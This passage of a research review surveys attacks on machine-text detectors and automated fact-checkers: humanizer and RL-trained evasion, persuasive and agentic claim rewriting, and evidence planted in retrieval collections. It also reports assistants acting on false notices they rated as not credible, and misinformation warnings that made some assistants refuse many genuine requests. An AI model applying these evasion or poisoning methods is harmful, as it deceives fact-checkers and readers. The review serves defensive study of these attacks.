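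A detector is itself a test of this kind, so the share of machine texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by no more than TV. Let $x$ be the share of human texts it flags. Then it catches at most $x + \text{TV}$ of the machine texts, and never more than all of them. The ROC-AUC is the average share caught as $x$ runs from 0 to 1, so

$$\text{ROC-AUC} \le \int_0^1 \min(x + \text{TV},\, 1)\, dx = \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}.$$

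For TV = 0.5 this gives $0.5 + 0.5 - 0.125 = 87.5\%$, and for TV = 0.2, $0.5 + 0.2 - 0.02 = 68\%$. The limits look harsher for a school or platform that can tolerate only a few false accusations.

| TV | Highest possible ROC-AUC | Most machine texts a detector can catch while flagging 1% of human texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 68% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 51% |
| 0.89 | 99.4% | 90% |

These are ceilings, and real detectors may do worse. In the example with the phrase, the ceiling is 68%, but a detector that looks for the phrase has a ROC-AUC of only 60%.

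The bound is a theorem, but the pessimistic conclusion people often draw from it also requires TV to shrink as language models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues found this trend in artificial data and in four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Nobody can measure TV directly for real text because there are far too many possible passages. The researchers instead sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups and compared the sequences of groups, which discards most of the information a detector could use.

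More recent results suggest that TV can still be large. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Gemini 3 Flash write new abstracts for 306 research articles from 2013–15. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 97% of these and none of the original abstracts, which implies a TV of roughly 0.97 or more for this kind of text. Better models don't necessarily write more like people, since their developers mostly train them to be useful. But this result may not hold for a model or tool built to avoid detection.

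### Why more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the bound looks discouraging only because it applies to one text at a time. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts, and small differences from human writing add up across them.

Suppose the phrase that appears in 60% of machine texts and 40% of human ones is still the only difference, but a detector receives 25 independent texts by the same author and flags the author if at least 13 contain the phrase. It will flag about 85% of machine authors and 15% of human ones. TV rises from 0.2 for one text to about 0.69 for 25, and approaches 1 as more texts are added. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of texts required for a given ROC-AUC grows roughly as $1/\text{TV}^2$, where TV is the value for one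 text, so halving it roughly quadruples the number required.

Researchers tested detectors on news articles and Wikipedia passages, using GPT-2 to write the machine versions. Giving a simple classifier two passages by the same author instead of one raised its ROC-AUC from 73% to 97%. Longer passages also helped. Paraphrasing reduced performance by about 15%, but detectors still improved as the passages got longer.

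The two papers are compatible, since both imply that detection is impossible if machine text matches human text exactly and otherwise depends on how much text the detector has. A teacher with one essay has little text to test, and a fact-checker with one sentence has almost none. Even a long text may help less than its length suggests, because sentences on the same topic resemble one another, so each adds less new information. A persuader could also spread its output over many accounts so that detectors have little text from any one of them.

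### Training the two sides against each other

The 2023 system *RADAR*, unrelated to the 2026 news system of the same name, was an early attempt to train a machine-text detector against an opponent. The opponent was a paraphraser that rewrote machine text and earned a higher reward the more human the detector scored the result. The detector then trained on human text, the original machine text and the new paraphrases. This cycle repeated until neither side's results changed much.

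On unaltered machine text, the detector trained in *RADAR* had a ROC-AUC of 85.6%, below the 90.4% of the best alternative. When GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased the text, that alternative fell to 42.6%, which means it more often than not rated the machine text as more human than human writing. *RADAR*'s detector stayed at 85.7%, while the next best reached 65.1%. *RADAR*'s detector had not trained against GPT-3.5-Turbo, so its resistance to paraphrasing extended to a new attacker. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo received no feedback from the detector, so the test did not cover attackers that adapt to it.

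By 2026 most of the gain had disappeared. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, tested the old detector on US government texts that newer models had rewritten in a typical machine style. Its ROC-AUC was 72%, and it fell to 65% after the texts were rewritten again by a freely available "humanizer", a model that makes machine text look human. Jev, a general-purpose model that answers multiple-choice questions, had no special training for the task but reached 86% on the humanized texts when simply asked who had written them. However, at its default threshold it also flagged 24% of the human originals as machine-written. Training against a paraphraser in 2023 had protected the detector from similar opponents, but it needed to train against newer ones to keep up.

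Developers can also train the text generator to evade detectors. *DAMAGE* (2025) describes earlier work in which Nicks and colleagues used a detector's output to train a language model to produce wording that the detector missed. In *StealthRL* (2026), a paraphraser trained against several detectors reduced the average share of machine texts caught to 2.4%, with the detectors set to flag 1% of human texts. The effect carried over strongly to two detectors not used in its training, which suggests that detectors rely on many of the same clues.

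In *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026), a generator's rate of evading the detector it trained against rose from 1.5% before training to 98.5% after. This result alone doesn't show how well the generator would evade other detectors. The generator's texts didn't become more elaborate or more humanlike, and high evasion could come from simpler language.

### Robust detection in 2025 and 2026

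An annual contest shows how detectors and attackers respond to each other. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) describes its "builder–breaker" format, in which some teams submit detectors and others submit altered machine texts meant to defeat them. According to *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026), the most successful evasion entry fooled the detectors 4.9% of the time in 2024 and 65.4% in 2025. Part of the increase may be because the organisers switched to a harder version of the detection task in 2025.

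Galat and Rizoiu then reproduced the winning methods of 2025 with four recent language models and trained a new detector on the results. Against this detector, the best of those methods succeeded at most 2.5% of the time and made the text easier to detect than ordinary machine text. But when the researchers had a model write in a style that wasn't in the detector's training data, the detector missed about 80% of the texts.

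The researchers tried to fix this by adding human writing in that style to the training data. The failure rate rose to 85%, although they had predicted it would fall to 20% or less. A plausible reason is that the detector now had human examples of the style but no machine examples, so it learned to treat the style as a sign of a human author. For a similar reason, Aarnes and Setty's models for checking numbers needed training on changes to the evidence as well as to the claims.

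The style that beat the repaired detector fooled a committee of three other detectors only 19% of the time. Another style fooled the committee 93% of the time but never fooled the repaired detector. The repaired detector and the committee resemble the two specialists in the invented game, each strong where the other is weak. Flagging a text whenever either one detects it would catch both styles, but would also combine many of their false positives.

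Most researchers alter only the machine texts, which makes it easy to overlook human texts wrongly flagged as machine-written. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, altered human texts in the same ways and tested nine detectors. In 39 of 162 combinations of detector and alteration, the detector seemed to improve when only the machine texts were altered. None of these improvements was significant when the human texts were altered too.

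In one case, altering the characters in machine-written texts in a way readers can't see raised a detector's ROC-AUC from 75% to 99.6%. When human texts were altered too, its ROC-AUC was 58% and it flagged 98% of the human texts at a threshold that had flagged 1% before, so it was mostly detecting the alteration. A simple clean-up of the characters brought false positives back to 1%, but no clean-up can restore replaced words. Binoculars, one of the better detectors, caught 74% of machine texts before word replacement and 30% after.

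The choice of measure can also hide a weakness. On unaltered text, Shill and Nandi found that the 2023 *RADAR* had a slightly higher ROC-AUC than Binoculars, 87% against 85%. But when both were set to flag 1% of human texts, RADAR caught only 24% of machine texts and Binoculars caught 74%. A single round of paraphrasing raised Binoculars' ROC-AUC to 94% but lowered its catch rate to 68%. This can happen because the ROC-AUC also counts thresholds that would flag far too many human texts. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner had already recommended reporting the catch rate at 1% false positives.

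Ordinary paraphrasing no longer gets past most detectors, but tools built for evasion still do. Karr and colleagues ran their machine-written and machine-edited abstracts through one commercial rewriting tool, and Pangram and its competitor GPTZero then each missed more than 96% of them. Before the rewriting, the two detectors had flagged between 38% and 80% of the machine-edited abstracts. An author who used AI to polish their own work was therefore more likely to be flagged than one who generated the whole text and disguised it. Karr and colleagues tested only one tool and one kind of writing, and they didn't check whether the disguised abstracts still made scientific sense.

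*Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) notes that detectors trained against attacks can perform at nearly chance level when they face stronger attacks. Testing has been slow to account for this. *WaveDetect* (2026), for example, reports strong results for a new detector, but only against a fixed list of 11 kinds of attack.

Disguised machine text may still be distinguishable from human text despite these failures, because an adaptive attacker only has to beat the detector in use, while the bound concerns the best possible detector. Jev's 86% on texts that defeated several other detectors shows that those texts still differed from human text in ways a detector could use.

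### What outside evidence changes

The bound's formula holds for any two groups of texts, so it also limits a fact-checker that has only the wording of a claim. Suppose half of all shorebird species incubate their eggs for 30 days and half for 50. A persuader writes true and false claims about these species in the same style and uses each number equally often in both groups. To a fact-checker with no information about birds, the two groups look identical. TV is therefore 0, and no amount of training will help the fact-checker do better than guessing.

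A field guide removes this limit because the verifier can compare each claim with an entry in the guide. If the guide is always right, all true claims and no false ones agree with their entries, so the total variation (TV) distance between the true and false claim-and-entry pairs is 1. Facts a language model learned in training can serve the same purpose, as long as the model recalls them correctly.

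Wang and colleagues used a simple program to compare the output of 11 commercial humanizers with the original texts. Each tool changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the quoted phrases were only sample wordings, but ten of the tools also altered a number or name in at least a fifth of the relevant documents. There were only about 20 such documents per tool, so the exact rates are uncertain. A reader who saw only the rewritten version usually could not detect a changed number, however good they were at recognising machine prose.

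Krishna and colleagues proposed storing everything a language model writes in a database and checking suspicious texts against it. In principle, this works even if the model writes exactly like a person. But Sadasivan and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing reduced the accuracy of such a detector from 100% to below 60%, because it could no longer match the texts to its records.

The evidence can also be wrong. If 10% of the field guide's entries give the wrong number and the claims are about randomly chosen species, the verifier will accept 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. An adaptive persuader would instead look up the guide's mistakes and repeat only those, and the verifier would accept all of its false claims.

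## How automated fact-checkers fare when claims are rewritten or evidence is planted

A fact-checker with reliable evidence avoids the limit on judging claims by their wording alone, but it still has to find the right evidence and compare it correctly with the claim. An opponent can make either step harder by rewriting the claim, or can plant false evidence.

### What the main benchmarks test

FEVEROUS resembles FEVER, the collection of claims with Wikipedia evidence, but its claims are longer and its evidence includes tables and lists. Models do well on both when researchers supply the correct evidence. Leite and colleagues did so in their tests and left out claims that Wikipedia can't settle. The best verifier correctly judged 94% of unaltered FEVER claims and 89% of unaltered FEVEROUS claims.

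LIAR-New and AVeriTeC are closer to a fact-checker's daily work. LIAR-New has 1,957 political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. According to *ClaimCheck* (2025), AVeriTeC has 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. For each claim, a system has to search web pages and decide whether they support it, refute it, conflict with one another or leave the matter open. HerO, the most accurate of the AVeriTeC systems that *ClaimCheck* compares, gave the right verdict on 75% of claims.

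A fact-checker can reach the right verdict from irrelevant evidence, so the AVeriTeC contest counts a correct verdict only if the system's evidence also passes a quality threshold (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025). The 2025 winner scored 33%, but that figure depends heavily on how the organisers judge evidence. Under the older method, the winner scored 41% and the fifth-placed system scored 49%, according to *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025). *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a winning score of 55% in a contest on claims that combine text and images, but the claims are too different for a direct comparison.

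*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov et al., 2026) tested the 2025 AVeriTeC winner and runner-up on other kinds of claims. On social media claims about the climate, which the systems had to check against 394,000 scientific abstracts, they were right only 40% and 37% of the time. A simple program that used only the words in the claim was right 60% of the time. Poor retrieval was partly to blame. Two Llama models lost 24 and 19 percentage points of accuracy on these claims when given retrieved passages. Replacing retrieved passages with the correct evidence raised the same models' accuracy by 14 to 22 points on each of four benchmarks.

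The simple program did so well only because the wording of the climate claims reveals many of the labels. Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, found a similar problem with PolitiFact. Language models that couldn't look anything up judged its recent claims more accurately than its older ones, even when the recent claims were newer than the models' training data. Recent false claims tended to be more sensational, so a model could often reject them by common sense. On Snopes, another fact-checking site, GPT-4o was nearly perfect on old claims, probably because it had seen them in training. It did worse on new ones until the researchers let it search Google, where it may have found an existing verdict. None of these advantages would help with a plausible false claim that nobody has checked yet.

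### Persuasive rewrites

Leite and colleagues attacked their verifiers with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model. It rewrote each claim 15 times, each time using a different persuasion technique, such as slogans, appeals to authority or deliberate vagueness. The table shows how accurate the verifiers were, when given the correct evidence, on the original claims, on rewrites that used a random technique, and on the most damaging of the 15 rewrites.

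| Verifier | FEVER: original | Random | Worst | FEVEROUS: original | Random | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 94% | 76% | 16% | 89% | 73% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 76% | 13% | 85% | 77% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 91% | 76% | 15% | 89% | 77% | 22% |

Rewriting claims with a randomly chosen persuasion technique lowered the verifiers' scores by up to 17.9 percentage points. Typos, synonyms, neutral paraphrases and similar changes lowered them by at most 10. Some of the difference may come from persuasive rewrites that the evidence no longer confirmed or refuted.

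All three verifiers are small. RoBERTa dates from 2019, and the researchers chose the other two to be about the same size as the attacker. Larger models may resist this kind of rewriting better, though a larger attacker might also write more damaging claims.

The worst-case attacker is very strong, mainly because it gets 15 attempts at every claim without penalty. It also sees the probability that the verifier assigns to "true", but yes-or-no verdicts would be enough to show whether any of the 15 had worked. The remaining accuracy of 13% to 16% on FEVER reflects both true claims rejected and false claims accepted. RoBERTa rejected at least one rewrite of nearly every true claim. Getting false claims accepted was harder, especially on FEVEROUS, where the success rate was 43%, compared with 76% on FEVER.

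Vagueness was the most effective technique for getting false claims accepted. When false claims that RoBERTa had rejected were reworded vaguely, it accepted 38% of them on FEVER and 15% on FEVEROUS with the correct evidence. Without evidence, it accepted 73% and 65%. Attacking someone's reputation or changing the subject almost never worked when the verifier had evidence. Leite and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's better results on FEVEROUS to the dataset's richer evidence. FEVEROUS claims are also about three times as long as FEVER claims, so one vague phrase leaves more detail to check.

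Vague claims are also bad search queries. Averaged over the two benchmarks, vagueness reduced the share of correct Wikipedia pages among the top five results by 54 percentage points for a keyword search and 44 points for a search that compares meanings. Repeating part of a claim fooled the verifier fairly often but barely affected the search. The researchers tested searching and judging separately, so the combined effect on a full pipeline is unknown.

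The verifiers in this experiment could only answer "true" or "false". A real fact-checker could reply that a claim is too vague to check, which would at least avoid endorsing it. The persuader might still succeed if readers take an unchecked claim to be true.

### Ten attempts against complete systems

In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) tested complete fact-checking systems that find their own evidence. Their attacker, built from GPT-4o, could rewrite each claim up to ten times and received only the system's verdict of true or false on each rewrite. After each failure, a second GPT-4o agent revised the attacker's instructions. The researchers ran this attack on 500 claims from LIAR-New and also ran a version with fixed instructions. They then tested a defence in which GPT-4o simplified each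 claim's wording before the system checked it.

| System | Accuracy before attack | Attack success, fixed instructions | Attack success, revised instructions | Success after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimBuster (keyword retrieval) | 61% | 95% | 97% | 58% |
| Verifact (Google search) | 82% | 36% | 40% | 21% |
| ICL (Google search) | 71% | 20% | 30% | 11% |
| Perplexity (live web search) | 86% | 15% | 20% | 10% |

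The 97% figure for ClaimBuster, an older system, overstates how useful the attack was to a persuader. When ClaimBuster finds no match for a claim, it reports that it doesn't have enough information, which the researchers counted as an error. A persuader can easily reword a false claim so that a keyword search fails, but this doesn't get the claim approved.

Among the three modern systems, the attack lowered Perplexity's accuracy from 86% to about 69% and left the other two at about 50%. These figures assume that the success rates refer to claims each system had first judged correctly, as the exact percentages suggest. Most of the effect came from repeated rewriting, since revising the instructions added only 4 to 10 percentage points. Older attacks that change individual words or characters succeeded less than 4% of the time on these systems. That comparison is a little unfair, because the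 older attacks require access to probabilities and had to be developed on a substitute model.

About 85% of the LIAR-New claims are false under the researchers' labels. A program that called every claim false would therefore be more accurate than every system except Perplexity, and no rewrite could make it approve a false claim. The table doesn't separate results for true and false claims, so it can't show how much of a system's resistance comes from distinguishing true claims from false ones and how much comes from a tendency to answer "false".

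Some successful attacks may have changed the claim's meaning. The rewrites often added words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially", and "the governor reportedly cut school funding" can be true when "the governor cut school funding" is false. Bethany and colleagues tried to reject rewrites that altered the meaning, using two similarity measures and a GPT-4o check. They calibrated the similarity thresholds against human judgements of 200 pairs of claims, but people didn't review the successful attacks.

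#### Whether simplification would survive an adaptive attacker

Simplification cut the attack success rate by 40–65%. It makes sense as a defence because the successful rewrites were longer and much harder to read than the originals. But the researchers don't report an attack on a system that already had the simplifier in place, so their attacker adapted to the fact-checker but not to the defence. Carlini and Wagner's work on altered images gives good reason to expect the defence to do worse against an attacker that can adapt to both. An attacker that saw verdicts on simplified text would probably stop relying on long sentences and look for wordings that still mislead after simplification.

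The researchers also don't report how simplification affects accuracy on ordinary claims. A developer would need to know this because simplification could remove a qualification that makes an honest claim true. The researchers don't report whether successful rewrites still work when they go through the system a second time without simplification, either. Some might fail anyway, because language models and live searches can give different results from one run to the next.

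#### Why the architectural explanations are uncertain

Bethany and colleagues associate a system's resistance with how it retrieves evidence, how closely it combines retrieval with judgement, and how accurate it was before the attack. They acknowledge that their explanations of which stage failed are correlational. The four systems also use different language models and instructions, and four examples are too few to separate so many influences. Verifact and ICL both search Google, and Verifact was the more accurate of the two, but the attack worked on it more often, so initial accuracy alone can't explain the ranking.

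An experiment could settle the question by changing only a system's search method. Another could restrict the attacker to one tactic, such as hedging, and record whether the system then found the wrong evidence or misread the right evidence. The ranking can still help somebody choose among these four products, but a developer can't use it to work out which part to replace.

### False news revised over several rounds

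The attackers described so far tried to change a claim's wording while keeping its meaning. A persuader that only needs some falsehood to go undetected can also change the false details. Chen and colleagues tested this using 431 NBC News stories from March 2024. A GPT-4o rewriter added believable errors to each story, and a GPT-4o detector with access to 811,000 other news articles rated the result's plausibility and explained the rating. The rewriter used the explanation to produce a new version. After six rounds, people removed invalid examples, leaving 402 true stories and 402 false ones.

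The detector's ROC-AUC fell from 82.4% on the first versions to 64.9% on the last. Four other detectors lost 12 to 14 percentage points, although the rewriter had never received feedback from them. With Google search instead of the news archive, the GPT-4o detector's score fell only from 93.1% to 86.1%. With no evidence, it fell from 58.5% to 48.8%, which is no better than guessing.

The detector stayed fixed throughout, so only the rewriter could adapt. (Retrieval also helps detectors that train in rounds against a generator.) The rewriter may have learned to put its errors into details that few other outlets had reported, where a detector is least likely to find a contradiction. But the information needed to check those details was usually available somewhere. Human accuracy was 99% in a check of 100 final versions, done with Google and without seeing the labels.

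### What checking costs

People can't check every article that carefully. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimated what it costs an AI agent to do it. Seven language models wrote misleading news articles on 60 topics, some invented and some based on real stories, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them using web search. On average, an article cost about 1.5 cents to write and 18 cents to check. Web searches made up nearly two-thirds of the checking cost.

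The cost of checking an article ranged from 3.6 times the cost of writing it for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 times for Grok-4.1-Fast. Most of that range comes from the cost of writing, which was 4.3 cents for Gemini's articles and 0.13 cents for Grok's. The cost of checking varied much less, from about 15 to 22 cents.

The benchmark's main score measures how much an article appears to merit checking, and how hard it appears to check, before anyone investigates it. The score is based on features such as specific claims, potential harm and references to well-known institutions. It doesn't measure whether a fact-checker reaches the right verdict. High-scoring articles may be checked first, taking up time that fact-checkers need for other claims. The invented articles often attributed statements to fictitious people while citing real institutions, so a quick search would confirm that the institutions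 exist.

In articles that one method produced from genuine stories, the agent still found support for about 83% of the claims, compared with 96% in the original stories. A fact-checker that picked three claims at random from such an article would miss all the unsupported ones more than half the time, since $0.83^3 \approx 0.57$.

A persuader loses much of this cost advantage when it has to get past a good verifier. Bethany and colleagues' attack cost \$0.30 to \$0.50 per claim and succeeded 20% of the time against Perplexity, so each success cost roughly \$1.50 to \$2.50. That is far more than the 18 cents Huang and colleagues' agent needed to check a whole article, though the comparison is rough because the tasks and prices differ. Still, reliably deceiving a fact-checker costs more than flooding it with cheap articles, which is nearly free.

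### Suspicion and its cost

A developer might respond to these attacks by making a system more suspicious. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, studied how this affects AI assistants that can take actions such as making payments or changing a calendar. They wrote 196 false notices, each paired with a genuine one from the same fictional organisation. An assistant rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7, and then a user asked it to do what the notice requested. All the actions were simulated.

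The five assistants carried out between 27% and 99% of the harmful requests in notices that they had rated 3 or lower, so a correct verdict did not reliably prevent harmful actions. Asking for the rating still helped somewhat, since harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average when the researchers skipped it.

A simple warning about misinformation reduced harmful actions in four of the five assistants, but it also made some of them less useful. The share of false notices Gemini-3.6-Flash acted on fell from 29% to 7%, but the share of genuine requests it carried out also fell, from 89% to 48%. With equal numbers of false and genuine notices, the warning would have blocked nearly twice as many of Gemini's legitimate actions as harmful ones. Qwen3-14B got better at rating notices after the warning but still acted on 97% of the false ones.

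Kanaan and colleagues also trained two models to refuse false notices and act on genuine ones, using 249 examples of each. They then tested the models on 204 adapted real-world scams and false claims, and on 203 genuine requests. The table shows the share of requests the models carried out.

| Model and test | Harmful, before training | Harmful, after | Genuine, before | Genuine, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
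| Llama 3.1 8B, rating first | 78% | 27% | 98% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no rating | 92% | 71% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 9B, rating first | 87% | 16% | 98% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 9B, no rating | 94% | 44% | 98% | 99% |

Training against misinformation didn't make Llama noticeably more reluctant to act on genuine information, but it did make Gemma more reluctant when the researchers asked for a rating first. Without a rating, both models kept acting on genuine requests but were much less protected against misinformation, and Llama's improvement varied a lot between training runs.

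The mix of training examples probably matters. Copies of the models that trained only on genuine notices acted on 97% to 99% of the harmful requests. Training on one kind of example likewise taught Aarnes and Setty's models to accept or reject claims containing numbers almost indiscriminately. Training on both kinds pushes a model to distinguish them, though it may learn an unreliable cue. The training and test requests used the same set of actions, and no attacker adapted to the trained models.

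Researchers who measure only how a model rates misinformation can miss that it has also become more suspicious of genuine information. In another of Kanaan and colleagues' tests, a message unrelated to misinformation lowered a Gemma model's average rating of AI-generated stories by 0.19 points and of genuine information by 0.30. The message made the model more sceptical and worse at telling the two apart. The test didn't measure the detection of falsehoods, however, because an audit of 150 of the generated stories found that most were true and none was verifiably false.

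### Planted evidence

A persuader who can't get a false claim past a fact-checker may be able to change what the fact-checker reads. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with 400 claims that GPT-4o had judged correctly using genuine evidence, then added up to five misleading passages per claim to the collections that fact-checkers searched. The passages were ordinary prose with no hidden instructions, and the attacker got no feedback from the target systems.

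With five planted passages per claim, 11 language models gave the attacker's chosen verdict 86% of the time on average when they read the top five search results, since planted passages could fill all five. When the models read ten results, at least half were genuine, but the attack still succeeded 75% of the time. Even a single planted passage among ten results changed GPT-4o's verdict on 21% to 48% of the claims, depending on the benchmark. GPT-4o and the other models tested are now fairly old.

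The researchers placed the passages in the collection themselves, so these figures don't show how often an attacker could do so. Some sources are easy to edit, and *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) cites a demonstration that an attacker could contaminate widely used data collections, including copies of Wikipedia, for less than \$60. A propagandist can also publish websites mainly for chatbots and fact-checkers. These sites don't need human readers, but a search engine still has to rank them above other sources. Wei and colleagues treat manipulating search results and planting documents as separate kinds of attack. The risk is probably greatest for obscure or very recent claims, because few genuine pages may compete with the planted ones.

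Fact-checkers that plan their own searches are also vulnerable. *Fact2Fiction* (2025) describes planting evidence to mislead such systems and finds that their published explanations help the attacker decide what to plant. Withholding the explanations would make this harder, but readers need them to judge whether a verdict is sound.

#### Contaminated training evidence

Planted passages can harm a fact-checker even if they never appear when it judges a new claim. Qazi and colleagues trained a fact-checker on contaminated evidence and tested it on clean evidence. The planted sentences contradicted the correct labels, for example by fluently denying true claims. They made up 3.1% of the evidence in one collection and 7.4% in the other, but took up as much as 35% of the places in the search results because they closely matched the claims.

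In the collection with six degrees of truth, the verifier's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, roughly halved, from about 0.27 to 0.14 (1 is perfect). In the collection with three verdicts, it fell only from about 0.57 to 0.53. The verifier had probably learned that evidence and verdicts often disagree, so it relied less on the evidence. The attack on SpamBayes worked similarly, since the filter learned misleading patterns from mail whose labels were all correct.

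Older filters for planted text look for clumsy or unusual passages, which language models can avoid writing. One such filter, whose designers had reported 94% accuracy, found only 27% to 38% of the planted sentences in this experiment. Qazi and colleagues propose a filter that takes 20 search results, measures how well each fits with the others in meaning and vocabulary, and discards the ten that fit worst. It removed 70% to 86% of the planted sentences, whereas discarding ten results at random would have removed about half. On the six-level collection, the new filter recovered 73% to 80% of the lost performance, and it did no measurable harm when there was no attack.

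The filter relies on most of the retrieved passages being genuine. If an attacker planted most of them, the planted passages would fit well with one another and the genuine ones would look out of place. The researchers also note that an attacker who knew about the filter could imitate the vocabulary of the genuine passages. They tested neither attack and call testing an adaptive attacker the most pressing next step.

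#### Independent sources and reputation

Another approach is to judge evidence partly by who published it. The reason is easiest to see with an idealised calculation. Suppose that each source is right with probability $r$ about a question with two possible answers, and that the sources make their mistakes independently. If $n$ sources agree, the odds in favour of their answer grow by a factor of

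$$\left(\frac{r}{1-r}\right)^n.$$

Suppose that three independent field guides, each 90% reliable, give the Malaysian plover's incubation period as 30 days. If the odds start even, the guides make that answer $9^3 = 729$ times as likely as the alternative. Now a persuader publishes five pages giving 50 days. If the verifier treats the pages as five independent, equally reliable sources, they contribute a factor of $9^5 = 59{,}049$ in the other direction, which makes the odds 81 to 1 in favour of the false answer. If it instead counts them as one source because they share a publisher, they contribute a factor of only 9, and the odds are 81 to 1 in favour of the true answer.

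Publishers can disguise common ownership by using several websites, so the verifier also needs to consider reputation. It might rate a website with no record as 50% reliable, which would give the website no influence however many copies the persuader made. But small errors add up. If the verifier rates unknown websites as 55% reliable and treats them as independent, 33 of them will outweigh the three field guides. A safer rule would limit the combined influence of all sources without an established record.

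A website's reputation should be as hard to fake as a sender's record was in email if the verifier judges reputation by the site's past accuracy. Popularity or link counts would be easier to fake.

Judging sources by reputation won't help when a trusted source is wrong or open to editing. It can also be hard to tell whether sources are independent. Ten newspapers that reprint one news agency's report are a single source for its facts, and a language model can reword a planted story so that the copies share few phrases. The verifier would have to trace where each publisher got its information, which many articles don't include.

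Strict rules about source reputation also make verifiers miss some true claims. A small local website may be the first to report a real event, and a verifier that gives the site no weight will reject or ignore the claim. The verifier could answer "not enough evidence" until an independent source confirms the report. This would protect it from many planted stories but delay approval of accurate news that few reliable sources have covered.

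## Training false-news generators and detectors in rounds

The fact-checkers in the last section stayed fixed while attackers adapted to them. Researchers who train both sides together have worked mostly with news. This approach grew out of earlier work that tested the two sides against each other only once.

### Grover and the detection of its own text

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) introduced Grover, a language model that writes a news article to fit a given headline, date and website. They turned copies of Grover into detectors by training each on 5,000 human-written and 5,000 machine-written articles. The largest copy told the two kinds apart with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best detector built from another model. Zellers and colleagues concluded that Grover was the best defence against its own articles, and that developers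 should therefore release strong generators.

Size explains much of that gap. The largest Grover had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while the rival detectors had at most 355 million. Against the largest generator, a Grover detector with 355 million parameters was right 79.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for a GPT-2 detector of the same size. Size also strongly affected the results when Grover detectors were tested against Grover generators of different sizes.

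| Detector | Against small generator | Against medium generator | Against large generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (124 million parameters) | 90.0% | 79.4% | 71.3% |
| Medium (355 million) | 98.7% | 91.0% | 79.5% |
| Large (1.5 billion) | 99.8% | 98.7% | 91.6% |

Zellers and colleagues traced the rest of Grover's advantage to how generators choose words. A generator that samples from all possible next words tends to produce odd text, so developers usually restrict it to the most likely ones, for example those that together make up 96% of the probability. People write without this limit. If 4% of a person's words fall outside it, the chance that a 100-word passage contains none of them is $0.96^{100}$, or less than 2%. A detector that ranks words as the generator does can find the cut-off and detect that no words fall outside it.

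The claim didn't hold up for long as a general rule. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reported that RoBERTa, which isn't built to generate text, recognised the largest GPT-2's output with about 95% accuracy and beat GPT-2 detectors of equal size. Grover's ready-made detector also did poorly on text from other generators, according to the survey *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020). In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023), Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues found that small, partly trained models made the best general-purpose detectors, and that sharing training data with the generator wasn't critical.

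Newer chatbots can't reliably recognise their own writing when asked. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, pick the author of a passage from a list of all ten. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. This doesn't directly test Grover's claim, because nobody trained these models for the task. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) did find some trace of the effect, in that models are less uncertain about the next word when they read their own text than when they read another model's.

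All of this concerns who wrote a text, and Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that their detectors relied on patterns in the wording instead of evidence. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* shows that such detectors are much worse at identifying false text than machine-written text. After training on examples, a Grover detector could spot articles containing a single machine-written sentence with 95% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 71% when separating true machine-written answers from false ones, and to 53% with human-written articles in which two negations had been added or removed. On the true and false answers, a person who couldn't look anything up did about as well as the detector (an F1 score of 0.68 against 0.71), while a person who could use outside sources scored 0.84.

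### One round of *RADAR*

The 2026 news system *RADAR* gives the detector outside sources and runs the contest in rounds. Each round starts from the same set of real news stories. The generator, a language model with about four billion parameters, rewrites each story with an important error, such as a wrong name, number or outcome. In one example, it kept the tone and structure of a report that the founders of the record label Roc-A-Fella opposed a court order, but named different founders. The generator is also given a few related articles as a guide to how real news of that kind reads.

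The detector, a small classifier, receives the altered story and the three closest matches from a news archive, then estimates the probability that the story is real. The researchers removed the original stories from the archive, but other outlets' reports of the same events remain.

If that probability is low, a copy of the generator's model without the adversarial training writes feedback for the generator. It is given the original story, the altered one, the detector's score and the words that most influenced the score. The feedback suggests why the detector caught the story and what to change, but it is an educated guess because the detector doesn't give reasons.

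The detector then trains on the new false stories and an equal number of real ones. To train the generator, the training program collects the rewrites that passed, picks one at random from the best, and makes one small adjustment to the generator's weights. In the next round, the generator receives the feedback and an example of an earlier success.

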